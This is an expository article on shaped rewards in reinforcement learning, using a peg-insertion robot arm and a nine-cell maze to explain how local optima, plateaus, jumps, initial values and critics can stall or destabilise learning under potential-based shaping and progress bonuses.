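# Local Optima, Plateaus and Jumps in Shaped Rewards: How They Stall Exploration and Destabilise Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning

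## Shaped rewards and what can be wrong with their shape

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. If a long task gives a reward only at the end, the agent may never find it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for apparent progress along the way, producing a shaped reward. Shaping can make long tasks much easier to learn, but agents with shaped rewards also get stuck at half-finished solutions, and some lose a skill after learning it. Published explanations differ on how much of this comes from the reward and how much from the learning algorithm.

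### The basic terms, on one small task

For example, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach for a peg, grasp it, lift it, align it over a socket and insert it (*Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*).

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, here the angles of the joints and the position of the peg. An *action* a is a command to the joints. The *policy* is the rule that picks actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. The network's weights are the policy's parameters. An *episode* is one attempt, from the arm's starting position to success or a time limit. In the simplest version of the task, the *reward* r is 1 on the step when the peg goes in and 0 on every other step.

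The *return* is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so quicker solutions score slightly higher. The discount factor also sets how far ahead rewards matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so rewards matter roughly two seconds ahead. If the insertion takes ten seconds at that setting, the final reward of 1 is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at the start of the episode.

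The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*: how much better the action is than the policy's average at that state. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate them. The critic can learn from the *temporal-difference error*,

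δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.50 with the peg held above the socket, and 0.60 after a small sideways movement that earns no reward. Then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094. The movement turned out better than the estimate, so the algorithm raises the estimate for the earlier state and makes the movement more probable next time. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual choice for training robots in simulation, works along these lines. It combines the errors from many steps and discourages any one update from moving the policy far.

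Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. The learner's credit horizon is the number of steps ahead that it effectively takes into account when it does this. The discount factor limits that horizon, and the way the algorithm combines errors can shorten it further.

### Why one reward at the end is not enough

Suppose the arm starts by moving at random, and random movement completes each of the five stages one time in ten. Then one attempt in 100,000 ends with the peg in the hole, and every other attempt has a return of zero. If the critic's estimates also start at zero, every temporal-difference error in those failed attempts is zero, so the arm learns nothing from them.

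Sutton and Barto (2018) call this the problem of sparse reward in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. They connect it with what Marvin Minsky in 1961 called the "plateau problem", in which a learner that gets no signal wanders aimlessly for a long time. They also point out that the difficulty depends partly on the policy. With the same reward, an arm that already holds the peg over the socket will find the hole fairly often.

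A shaped reward adds a second term F to the task reward R. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains on R + F, but its performance is still measured on R alone. (Sutton and Barto instead use "shaping" for the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of starting with an easily earned reward and gradually changing it into the real one.) The added term can guide a robot arm through reaching and grasping long before it inserts a peg, but it can also teach behaviour that earns F without completing the task. Bahrpeyma gives the standard cautionary example, a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a reward for progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, describe the equivalent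 problem for a robot arm, which may learn to hover near the target indefinitely without putting the object down.

One form of F rules out this kind of profit. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), the potential, which estimates how close that state is to success, and sets

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 0.4 with the peg in the gripper at table height and 0.6 with the peg in the air, and γ is 0.99, then lifting the peg earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194. Lowering it again earns 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.204. An arm that repeatedly lifts and lowers the peg therefore loses 0.01 per cycle.

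A *progress bonus* is an added reward for apparent progress that does not have this form. Say the arm gets 0.2 for every lift and nothing for lowering. If it keeps lifting and lowering indefinitely, the discounted total comes to about 10, against at most 1 for inserting the peg. The best policy for the shaped reward is therefore to repeat this cycle instead of inserting the peg.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma separates whether shaping preserves the optimum from whether it makes learning easier, and finds much less theory on the second question. This gap matters because the guarantee holds for poorly chosen potentials as well as good ones. If the potential is highest in the wrong corner of a room, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may not learn it.

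### Local optima, plateaus and jumps

The potential is like the height of a landscape in which each state is a location. A good potential rises steadily from the start of the task to the goal.

A *local optimum* is a state that no small change improves, although a better state exists. Suppose the potential rises as the straight-line distance between the tip of the peg and the bottom of the hole shrinks, and the hole sits inside a raised socket. An arm that brings the peg down on the wrong side of the rim ends with the tip against the socket's outer wall, perhaps a centimetre from the goal. To get in, it has to lift the peg over the rim, which increases the distance and so lowers the potential. The *exit distance* is the number of steps from a local optimum to the nearest state with a higher potential.

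A *plateau* is a region where the height hardly changes, so it gives no direction. For example, if the potential counts finished stages, the count stays at three from when the peg leaves the table until it lines up with the socket. With γ = 0.99, every step in between earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, whichever way the arm moves.

A *jump* is a large change in reward between neighbouring states or actions. The stage count has this fault too, because an arm that loosens its grip very slightly over the socket may drop the peg and lose several stages in one step. Some jumps come from the physics rather than the designer's reward formula, since a tiny change in grip can determine whether the peg slips.

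Minsky (1961) described these problems in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* when discussing hill-climbing, a search method that makes small changes and keeps those that help. The search can stop at a false peak, but Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the greater trouble was finding any significant peak at all. He described a "Mesa Phenomenon", named after the flat-topped hills, in which a small change to one setting usually either does nothing or changes performance a great deal. He concluded that a useful search would need steps so large that it would hardly count as hill-climbing. The stage-counting potential has this mesa shape, with plateaus that end in jumps.

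Many papers call a local optimum a "local minimum", which is confusing when the agent is maximising its return. The term presumably comes from the rest of machine learning, where training usually minimises a loss. Negating the return turns every maximum into a minimum, so both terms describe the same problem. MIT's *Hill Climbing Issues* (2004), a teaching slide, gives gradient descent as another name for hill-climbing and lists "local maxima / local minima" as a single problem. Minelli and colleagues use "shaped-reward local minimum" to describe a policy that has collected every intermediate reward within its reach, and whose next reward requires an event that its own movements rarely produce.

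### Three surfaces that are easy to confuse

That last example concerns a policy, whereas the peg against the socket wall concerns a state. People often conflate the two when they discuss "the reward landscape", which actually involves three surfaces.

| Surface | What a point on it is | What its height is | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | A state | An estimate of closeness to success, fixed or learned | The designer, or a training procedure if the potential is learned |
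| Critic's values | A state | The critic's current estimate of future return | Every update of the critic |
| Return landscape | One setting of all the policy's parameters | The expected return of that policy | The task, the reward and the discount factor |

The undated text *Hill Climbing* describes the general idea behind the return landscape. Each location is a parameter setting of the learning system, altitude measures how good that setting is, and the climber uses only information about the ground nearby. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted parts of the return landscapes of 27 widely used test environments. Games with sparse reward often had large flat regions. Many environments also had "cliffs", where the return holds steady or improves for a short distance in the direction of the policy gradient (the estimated uphill direction) and then drops sharply.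 Flat regions are not always a problem, since the plateau in CartPole, a simple balancing task, is at the top of the landscape.

The critic's surface depends on the discount factor γ as well as the reward. In Murphy's example, a strip of three states leads to a goal worth 1, and the reward stays the same while γ changes. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable values along the strip are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which form a clear slope. With γ = 1, they are 1, 1 and 1, a plateau. With γ = 0, they are 0, 0 and 1, a plateau followed by a jump.

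A trap on one surface need not be a trap on another. The arm with its peg against the socket wall sits at a local optimum of the potential, but a critic with accurate values and a long enough horizon would value lifting the peg more than staying put, because insertion is only a few steps away. Even when the potential rises perfectly from table to socket, the critic's estimates can still create a trap. Minelli and colleagues describe a case in which an arm knocks the peg over while exploring, the critic lowers its estimates for all the surrounding states, and the policy stops going there, although most of the movements on the way were right. The return landscape can also have a cliff where no reward term jumps. For example, a walking robot with a barely stable gait may fall after a tiny change to its network's weights.

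Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured how closely the critic's values track the actual return. They took PPO policies at the end of training on four simulated locomotion tasks and sampled 10,000 small batches of data per task. They made an update from each batch, then recorded the new policy's return and the critic's values. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Hopper and 0.49 on Ant, but only 0.20 on Walker2D, where the critic's values are therefore a poor guide to which updates will lower the return.

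Jabs and colleagues also propose that this weak link causes unstable training. Their evidence for this is suggestive at most, and much weaker than the evidence that the two surfaces differ. A critic with a penalty on heavy-tailed value estimates cut the spread of returns after an update by about 75% on Walker2D, but they did not report whether the penalty also brought the critic closer to the returns.

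### What the failures look like on a learning curve

A learning curve plots return against the amount of training. In *exploration stagnation*, the curve rises and then flattens below the best possible return, while the agent stops reaching new useful states. In *training collapse*, the curve rises, then falls and stays low.

The peg task shows stagnation. Averaged over five runs, PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift, but then its return stopped improving, and the insertion reward stayed at zero throughout. Minelli and colleagues add that PPO occasionally completes the task after a long plateau. A flat curve is therefore evidence of stagnation only within a given training budget, and a longer run might have succeeded.

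*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies collapse in a repeated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A tiny change in the bid can separate winning from losing. The agents could improve substantially and then shift to a reward persistently near zero, because the policy now rarely sampled informative bids. The reward curve is flat from then on, so someone who saw only the last part would mistake the collapse for stagnation.

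Curves can mislead in other ways. The hovering arm may earn more and more shaped reward while its task reward stays at zero, so the curve's meaning depends on which reward is plotted. Averaging several runs can make one complete collapse look like a mild general decline. Xu and colleagues use *potential collapse* for a different kind of collapse, in which a late failure within a single episode cancels all the shaping reward earned earlier in that episode.

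### Four candidate causes

Xu and colleagues attribute these failures at least partly to the potential, writing that "local basins and plateaus" in it can trap exploration. If they are right, repairing the potential alone should allow the same learner to succeed.

The learner's credit horizon and initial values are another possible explanation. A learner with a short horizon stops at a dip in the potential that one with a longer horizon would cross. Initial values steer the agent before it has any experience, and Sutton and Barto recommend putting a designer's hints there rather than in the reward. This explanation is hard to separate from the shape of the potential. Murphy and Bahrpeyma both report a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for learners that store their values in a table, adding potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the values at Φ. For these learners, a bad potential therefore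 has the same effect as a bad initial guess.

Minelli and colleagues attribute the plateau to the critic. Once every attempt ends in the same partial solution, the returns are all the same and the critic learns to predict them. The advantages then shrink to noise, leaving no signal to favour one action over another. They kept the stage rewards but gave PPO a critic that scores individual actions, along with a lower limit on the randomness of the policy. The arm left the plateau after roughly 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. Ordinary PPO with the same limit on randomness did not reliably escape. The stage rewards therefore did not make the task unlearnable, at least in this one simulation. They did not test a better-shaped reward with the original critic, which might also have worked.

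The last possible explanation is the size of the policy updates. Sullivan and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, an older algorithm that doesn't restrain large policy changes as PPO does, at the cliffs they had found. A2C often moved into regions of low return, which PPO avoided. But update size can explain these drops only where there is a cliff, and the shape of the reward may have created it.

These causes can act together. In the auction experiments of Kumar and colleagues, controlling the size of the updates kept REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that can run without a critic, learning steadily, but some runs with a critic still collapsed. Near one of those collapses, the critic's errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of bids on either side of the winning threshold. The jump in the reward was there from the start, but it encouraged bidding too low only once the critic's estimates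 were wrong.

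## What the proofs say about potential-based shaping

Under the 1999 invariance theorem of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but the theorem does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy. A nine-cell maze shows the difference and is small enough to check by hand.

The agent starts in cell s0 and has to reach the goal, s8. A wall stands between s2 and the goal, so the only route goes round it, through s3 to s7 in order. In each cell the agent can step forward along the route, step back, or bump into a wall and stay where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

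The designer sets the potential Φ to minus the number of grid steps to the goal, ignoring the wall. At each step, the agent receives a shaping reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

| Cell | Grid distance to goal | Φ | F for stepping forward | F for bumping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | 4 | −4 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| s1 | 3 | −3 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| s2 | 2 | −2 | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| s3 | 3 | −3 | −0.96 | 0.03 |
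| s4 | 4 | −4 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| s5 | 3 | −3 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| s6 | 2 | −2 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| s7 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| s8 | 0 | 0 | (goal) | (goal) |

Entering s2 from s1 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02. Leaving s2, either towards the goal or back to s1, gives 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. Bumping into the wall at s2 gives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. s2 is a local optimum because both ways out of it lower the potential, even though s7 and s8 have higher potentials than s2.

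### The shaping rewards cancel

Write x₀, x₁, …, x_T for the cells the agent occupies at successive times. The discounted total of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(x₁), and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every potential in the middle, so only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

This is a telescoping sum. In the maze, Φ is 0 at the goal and −4 at the start, so an agent that walks directly to the goal collects exactly 4 in shaping reward. An agent that bumps the wall fifty times at s2 before walking on collects the same total. If it bumps forever, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the total still approaches 4. Only the task reward differs between the three cases. Discounted to the start, it is 0.93 for the direct walk, 0.56 for the delayed one and 0 for the agent that never arrives.

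The shaping terms cancel along each path separately. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the cancellation therefore also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings, even though the original theorem assumes a policy that sees the full state.

Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof works on action values instead of paths. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets it out in lecture slides. The best possible action values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by the reward it brings and the value of the best action after it:

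Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation again, with R + F in place of R and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the optimal action values in the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state doesn't change. At s2, stepping forward and then walking to the goal is worth 0.951 without shaping and 2.951 with it. Bumping once first lowers these values to 0.941 and 2.941.

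Klassen adds that the same subtraction holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. With no discounting (γ = 1), the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further reward, and that the potential of that state is zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gets the same result by writing the task as a linear programme. Its variables are the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Adding up all the shaping rewards cancels every variable and leaves minus the average potential of the starting states, which no choice of policy can change.

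The converse also holds. If F does not have the potential-based form, it changes the best policy in some task (Parr 2024, lecture slides *Shaping*). A designer who knows how actions lead to states can use other forms without changing the best policy, such as Grześ's example of an F whose expected value is the same constant for every action in every state. But designers of long tasks rarely know how actions lead to states in enough detail to do this.

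### How far ahead the learner has to look

The invariance theorem is about returns over the whole future. Suppose instead that a learner at s2 adds up only the next n rewards. The telescoping formula gives its totals for leaving s2 and for staying and bumping into the wall.

| Steps ahead | Walk towards the goal | Keep bumping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −1.92 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.91 | 0.06 |
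| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

The totals are equal at four steps because s6 has the same potential as s2. Leaving gives a higher total only at five steps, when the agent reaches s7, the nearest cell with a higher potential. The exit distance of s2 is therefore five. The task reward doesn't affect these totals because it arrives on the sixth step.

A learner can also look one step ahead and add its own estimate of what follows. If its estimates are accurate, one step is enough, because the estimate for s3 accounts for the rest of the path to the goal. Whether s2 is a trap therefore depends on these estimates, whose starting values are set by the designer or the software.

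### Initial values and the two runs at s2

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this connection exact. He compared two learners that store their action values in a table. One starts with values Q₀ and gets the shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀ + Φ and gets none. Give both the same experience, and the correction to the value of action a in state s is the same for each:

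r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q₀ + Δ)(s′, a′) − (Q₀ + Δ)(s, a),

where Δ is the total of earlier corrections. In the shaped learner the two potentials come from the reward, and in the other they come from the starting values. By induction the tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). Nearly all learners choose between actions by the differences in value within a state, so the two also behave identically. Wiewiora's result covers Q-learning and its close relatives. It needs a fixed potential. When the potential changes during training, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the best policy still survives, but no choice of starting values reproduces the learning.

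After each step, Q-learning moves the value of the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next cell. Moves in this maze always have the same outcome, so let each update replace the old value completely. All values start at zero, and the agent is greedy, meaning it always picks the action with the highest value. Suppose its first action at s2 is a bump.

In the first run, ordinary steps have no task reward. The bump gives a reward of 0.02 and leads back to s2, where the highest value is still zero, so its new value is 0.02. This is now the highest value in the cell, so the agent bumps again. The value becomes 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0398, and after n bumps it is 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ). It rises towards 2 and the agent never leaves, although leaving is worth 2.95. Stepping forward first would only have delayed this, because that action's value would have dropped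 to −0.97, and on the next visit the untried bump, still at zero, would have had the higher value.

In the second run every step has a reward of −1, including the last, and reaching the goal adds nothing. The first bump now gives 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. Its value falls below those of the untried actions, so the agent tries one of them. It may go back to s1 first, or come back from s3, where a backward step gives 0.02 and a forward step −1.96. But each return lowers the values around s2 a little more. Bumping forever would be worth −98, while leaving is worth −3.85. The falling values pass −3.85 long before they would reach −98, so the agent goes on round the wall.

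Both runs use the same potential, with the same local optimum. Wiewiora's equivalence explains why they behave differently. Shaping with Φ = −2 at s2 is like starting every action there at −2 with no shaping. When steps have no penalty, the true value of leaving is 0.95, so −2 is far too pessimistic and any action that isn't penalised looks like an improvement. When each step has a reward of −1, the true value of leaving is −5.85, so −2 is optimistic and every action turns out worse than its estimate until the agent finds the way out. Wiewiora cites similar earlier results for tasks with a goal. If the initial values are too low, first reaching the goal can take exponentially many steps in the size of the task. With optimistic values and predictable moves, it takes only polynomially many.

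A designer can also make the values optimistic by adding a constant to the potential. If the designer adds 5 to Φ everywhere except at the goal, again with no step penalty, bumping at s2 gives a reward of −0.03 instead of 0.02, and its value falls.

| Setting | Starting value | Value of bumping forever at s2 | Value of leaving s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps free | 0 | 2 | 2.95 |
| Steps cost 1 | 0 | −98 | −3.85 |
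| Steps free, Φ raised by 5 | 0 | −3 | −2.05 |

Leaving is better in every row, as the theorem requires, and by the same 0.95 in the first and last rows. The greedy agent gets stuck only where the starting value is lower than the reward from the trap.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test for a single step. If every action value starts at Q_init, the first update of an action moves it towards R′ + γQ_init, where R′ is the task reward plus the shaping reward. The value therefore rises if

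R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init

and falls if R′ is smaller. They ask three things of a useful potential: the value should rise after a step to a higher potential, fall after a step to a lower one, and not rise after standing still. With free steps, the maze fails only the last of these, because bumping pays 0.02 and the threshold is 0. With a cost of 1, bumping pays −0.98 and passes. Neither version rewards the step from s2 to s3, which the agent needs, and their second requirement actually forbids it. Their conditions make a learner follow the potential faithfully, so they help most when the potential is right.

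They also derive a correction that cancels the mismatch between rewards and initial values. It adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes each ordinary reward by b, where b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r and r is the usual step reward. In the maze with a step cost of 1, b = 1, which cancels the cost that was pushing the agent out of s2 and returns the agent to the situation in the first run. The correction suits potentials between 0 and 1, which Müller and Kudenko use in their experiments, because standing still never earns a positive shaping reward with such potentials.

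Even a perfect potential does not solve this problem. Klassen notes that with Φ = V*, the best achievable value of each state, every state's best value in the shaped task becomes zero and learning should be easy. In the maze with free steps, a forward step from s2 gives a shaped reward of exactly 0 and a bump gives −0.0095. But if every action value starts at −1, the first bump has a target of −0.0095 − 0.99 = −0.9995, slightly above −1, so its value rises and the greedy agent keeps bumping. This potential has no local optimum, so the starting values alone are enough to trap the agent.

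None of this affects a planner that knows the maze. Value iteration, which recalculates every cell in each sweep, gets all the values right after eight sweeps with the original potential and zero starting values. Q-learning faces a harder problem because its current values determine which experience it gets next. Parr describes the damage from a terrible potential as limited, since the best policy remains the same. That is fair for a learner that keeps trying every action in every cell, but the greedy agent at s2 does not, and the theorem puts no limit on how long it stays there.

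### What changes with a critic

Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a counterpart of Wiewiora's equivalence for algorithms with a critic, such as PPO. Suppose the critic of the shaped task is V′ = V − Φ. Its temporal-difference error is

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ.

The potentials cancel, so the policy gets the same updates as it would without shaping. In the maze, a critic with accurate values for the walk to the goal gives s2 a shaped value of 2.951 and s3 a shaped value of 3.961. The error for stepping forward is −0.97 + 0.99 × 3.961 − 2.951 = 0, so the apparent penalty disappears. The error for bumping is −0.0095, the small loss from arriving one step later.

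So shaping influences such a learner only while the critic differs from V − Φ. A new critic usually does, because its estimates start near zero. Because of this early error, a good potential can guide the policy before the critic has learned anything, and a bad one can mislead it. The identity also holds only if the software handles time limits correctly and does not rescale rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention that their critic may be unable to represent V − Φ, because their agent sees only the cells around it while Φ depends on its position in the whole maze.

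*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for policy-gradient methods, where adding potential-based shaping is the same as subtracting Φ(s) from the action value as a baseline. A baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. So with exact action values, the dip after s2 does not affect the average update. A potential close to the true value reduces the noise, and a poor one can increase it.

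PPO lies between these cases. It usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up temporal-difference errors and weights the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ. The setting λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value shortens the credit horizon. Suppose the critic still outputs zero everywhere and steps carry no penalty. With λ = 0.95, a complete walk from s2 to the goal scores 2.15 and endless bumping scores 0.34. With λ = 0.5, the walk scores −0.95 and bumping 0.04. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.75. At the common setting of 0.95, then, the dip does not stop PPO from crediting a successful walk correctly. But the agent still has to complete that walk by chance at least once, and every shorter excursion that ends at s3 or s4 discourages it from leaving.

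### Where the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves one term that depends on the agent's behaviour, γ^T Φ(x_T), the discounted potential of the state in which the episode ends. Grześ uses an example with two goals to show that this term can change which action is optimal. One action leads to a goal that pays nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other leads to a goal that pays 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the goal that pays nothing becomes the optimal choice.

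Earlier work had suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states before the goals. He instead sets Φ to zero wherever an episode stops. If the agent passes through the same state midway through another episode, it keeps its usual potential there. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(x₀) for every episode, and the guarantee holds again.

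The rule preserves the best policy but can make single steps misleading. Suppose lava that kills the agent replaces the wall beside s2. The lava ends the episode, so its potential is zero, and stepping into it from s2 gives a shaping reward of 0 + 2 = 2. No forward step in the maze gives more than 1.03. Over the whole episode, the lava has no advantage over the goal, since walking to s2 and dying gives a discounted shaping total of 4, the same as reaching the goal. Only the task reward makes the goal better than the lava, and an agent that has never reached the goal has never received that reward.

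Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove this for any potential that is negative everywhere except where episodes end. It happens even if the distances account for walls and lava. With such a shortest-path potential, a fatal step gives a larger shaping reward than the best step toward the goal whenever the goal is more than one step away. In their experiments, shaping with this rule increased deaths early in training.

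Time limits cause the same problem less visibly. Under Grześ's rule, an agent bumping at s2 when time runs out gets 2 for its last bump instead of 0.02. Müller and Kudenko warn that potentials shifted far below zero make this last reward large, and some of their agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar avoid this reward by keeping the ordinary potential at the time limit. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

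Canonaco and colleagues show when this shortcut is safe. In goal-reaching tasks, the ranking is correct among all policies that reach the goal within the limit. In other tasks, the limit must be long enough that the leftover term is too small to reverse the order of the best and second-best policies.

### Rewards for standing still and penalties for progress

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

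F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. The second applies at every step, whether the agent moves or not. In the maze it is 0.01 times the distance to the goal, so bumping gives a reward of 0.02 at s2 and 0.04 at s4, which is further away. These rewards are harmless in a discounted total, because it telescopes, but an undiscounted sum does not. An agent that walks to s2 and bumps until a limit of 324 steps collects 8.49 in undiscounted shaping rewards. One that goes straight to the goal collects 4.18, or 5.18 with the task reward. In a training log that adds up rewards without discounting, the agent that fails therefore looks much better than the one that succeeds. With discounting, the totals are 3.92 and 4.93, so the successful agent correctly scores higher.

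Adding a constant c to the potential lowers the reward for every ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and for the last step by c. The discounted total of each finished episode falls by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Raising Φ by 5 turned bumping from a gain into a loss, but it also changed the reward for stepping into the goal from 1 + 1 = 2 to −3. An agent at s7 that has taken this step once values it at −3, while each bump loses only 0.04. It would take 138 bumps in a row for the value of bumping to fall below that of reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko express the same limit as a bound. With zero initial values, the potential just before the goal must be smaller than the reward for reaching it, or the final step looks like a loss.

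Positive potentials have a further problem, which affects tasks with many small steps. Suppose a step raises the potential by δ. It earns a negative reward if γ(Φ + δ) − Φ < 0, that is, if

δ < ((1 − γ)/γ)Φ.

Müller and Kudenko derive this threshold for any continuous potential. If the potential rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, every step towards the goal earns a negative reward once Φ passes about 0.099, so the agent is penalised for nine-tenths of a perfect path. The inequality shows that this problem occurs at high potentials, where a step has to make more progress to earn a positive reward, although Müller and Kudenko write that it occurs at low ones, early in the episode.

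An agent can still learn to move forward when progress earns a negative reward. At Φ = 0.5, a forward step earns −0.00401, standing still −0.005 and a backward step −0.00599. The forward step ranks highest because the reward equals γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s), and the second term is the same for every action in the state. A learner can compare the three actions correctly once it has tried them all, but if it has tried only the forward step, it compares −0.00401 with the untried actions' initial values of zero and switches to one of them. This adds a few tries per state in a small table, but in a task with millions of states it may mean trying the wrong actions in most of them.

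As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko use the exponential potential 32^Φ. Whether a step earns a positive reward then depends only on δ and no longer on the height. With γ = 0.99, any step above about 0.003 earns one. A step of 0.001 would still earn a negative reward, and making it positive would take a base of more than 20,000.

### Why a progress bonus is worse

The simplest progress bonus, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), rewards increases in the potential and ignores decreases. In the maze it gives 1 for each step from s1 to s2 and nothing for going back. An agent that moves between the two cells forever receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Walking from s1 to the goal yields 5.8, including the task reward. As with the arm that kept lifting and lowering its peg, repeating the loop is the best policy for the shaped reward.

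Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that this bonus gives a positive total reward for every loop on which the potential varies. The potential rises and falls by equal amounts around a loop, and the bonus rewards every rise. Potential-based shaping can also give a positive total for a loop. Going from s1 to s2 and back earns a discounted 1.02 − 0.96 = 0.06, because the potentials are negative. But repeating that loop forever earns 3 in total, exactly what the shaping gives for any other trajectory from s1.

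Giving each bonus only once stops the repetition but, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, does not restore the guarantee, because a one-time bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. If a side room in the maze gave a reward of 1 on the first visit and took ten extra steps to visit, the best policy would go there first, delaying a goal worth at most 1. Bonuses at every step are even riskier because they can reward an agent for prolonging the episode.

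Converting an arbitrary bonus into the safe form has also been difficult. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method that appeared to do this for any bonus that depends on a single step. In 2022, a group including one of the method's inventors proved that it protects only the first action of an episode and that later actions may be wrong.

Exact potential-based shaping can therefore trap a learner, as it does at s2, but it cannot change which policy is optimal. A progress bonus can do both. Under potential-based shaping, higher initial values, a longer credit horizon or more exploration can get the agent out of s2, because leaving is still optimal. With a progress bonus, the same changes make the agent better at finding the loop between s1 and s2 and staying in it.

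## How much exploration flat and misleading potentials cost in theory

Leaving s2 is always the best choice under potential-based shaping, but an agent may need anywhere from a few attempts to an extremely large number before it leaves. Several theoretical results bound this number. Most cover one particular algorithm, so their bounds may not apply to the learner a robotics team uses.

### The reward horizon

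*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) introduced the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first. A task has a reward horizon of n if, in every state the best policy visits, the plan with the highest total reward over the next n steps begins with the right action. The agent must also be able to identify that plan despite noise in a reasonable number of tries.

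In the nine-cell maze without shaping, the reward horizon is 8, because an agent at s0 gets no reward until its eighth step. If the potential counts steps along the real route, the horizon is 1, since the forward step has the highest shaped reward in every cell. The potential that ignores the wall lowers the horizon only to 7, so by this measure one dip in the wrong place removes nearly all the benefit of shaping. The first cell with a higher potential than s2 is s7, seven steps from s0, so an agent at s0 that looks only six steps ahead loses nothing by bumping into a wall first.

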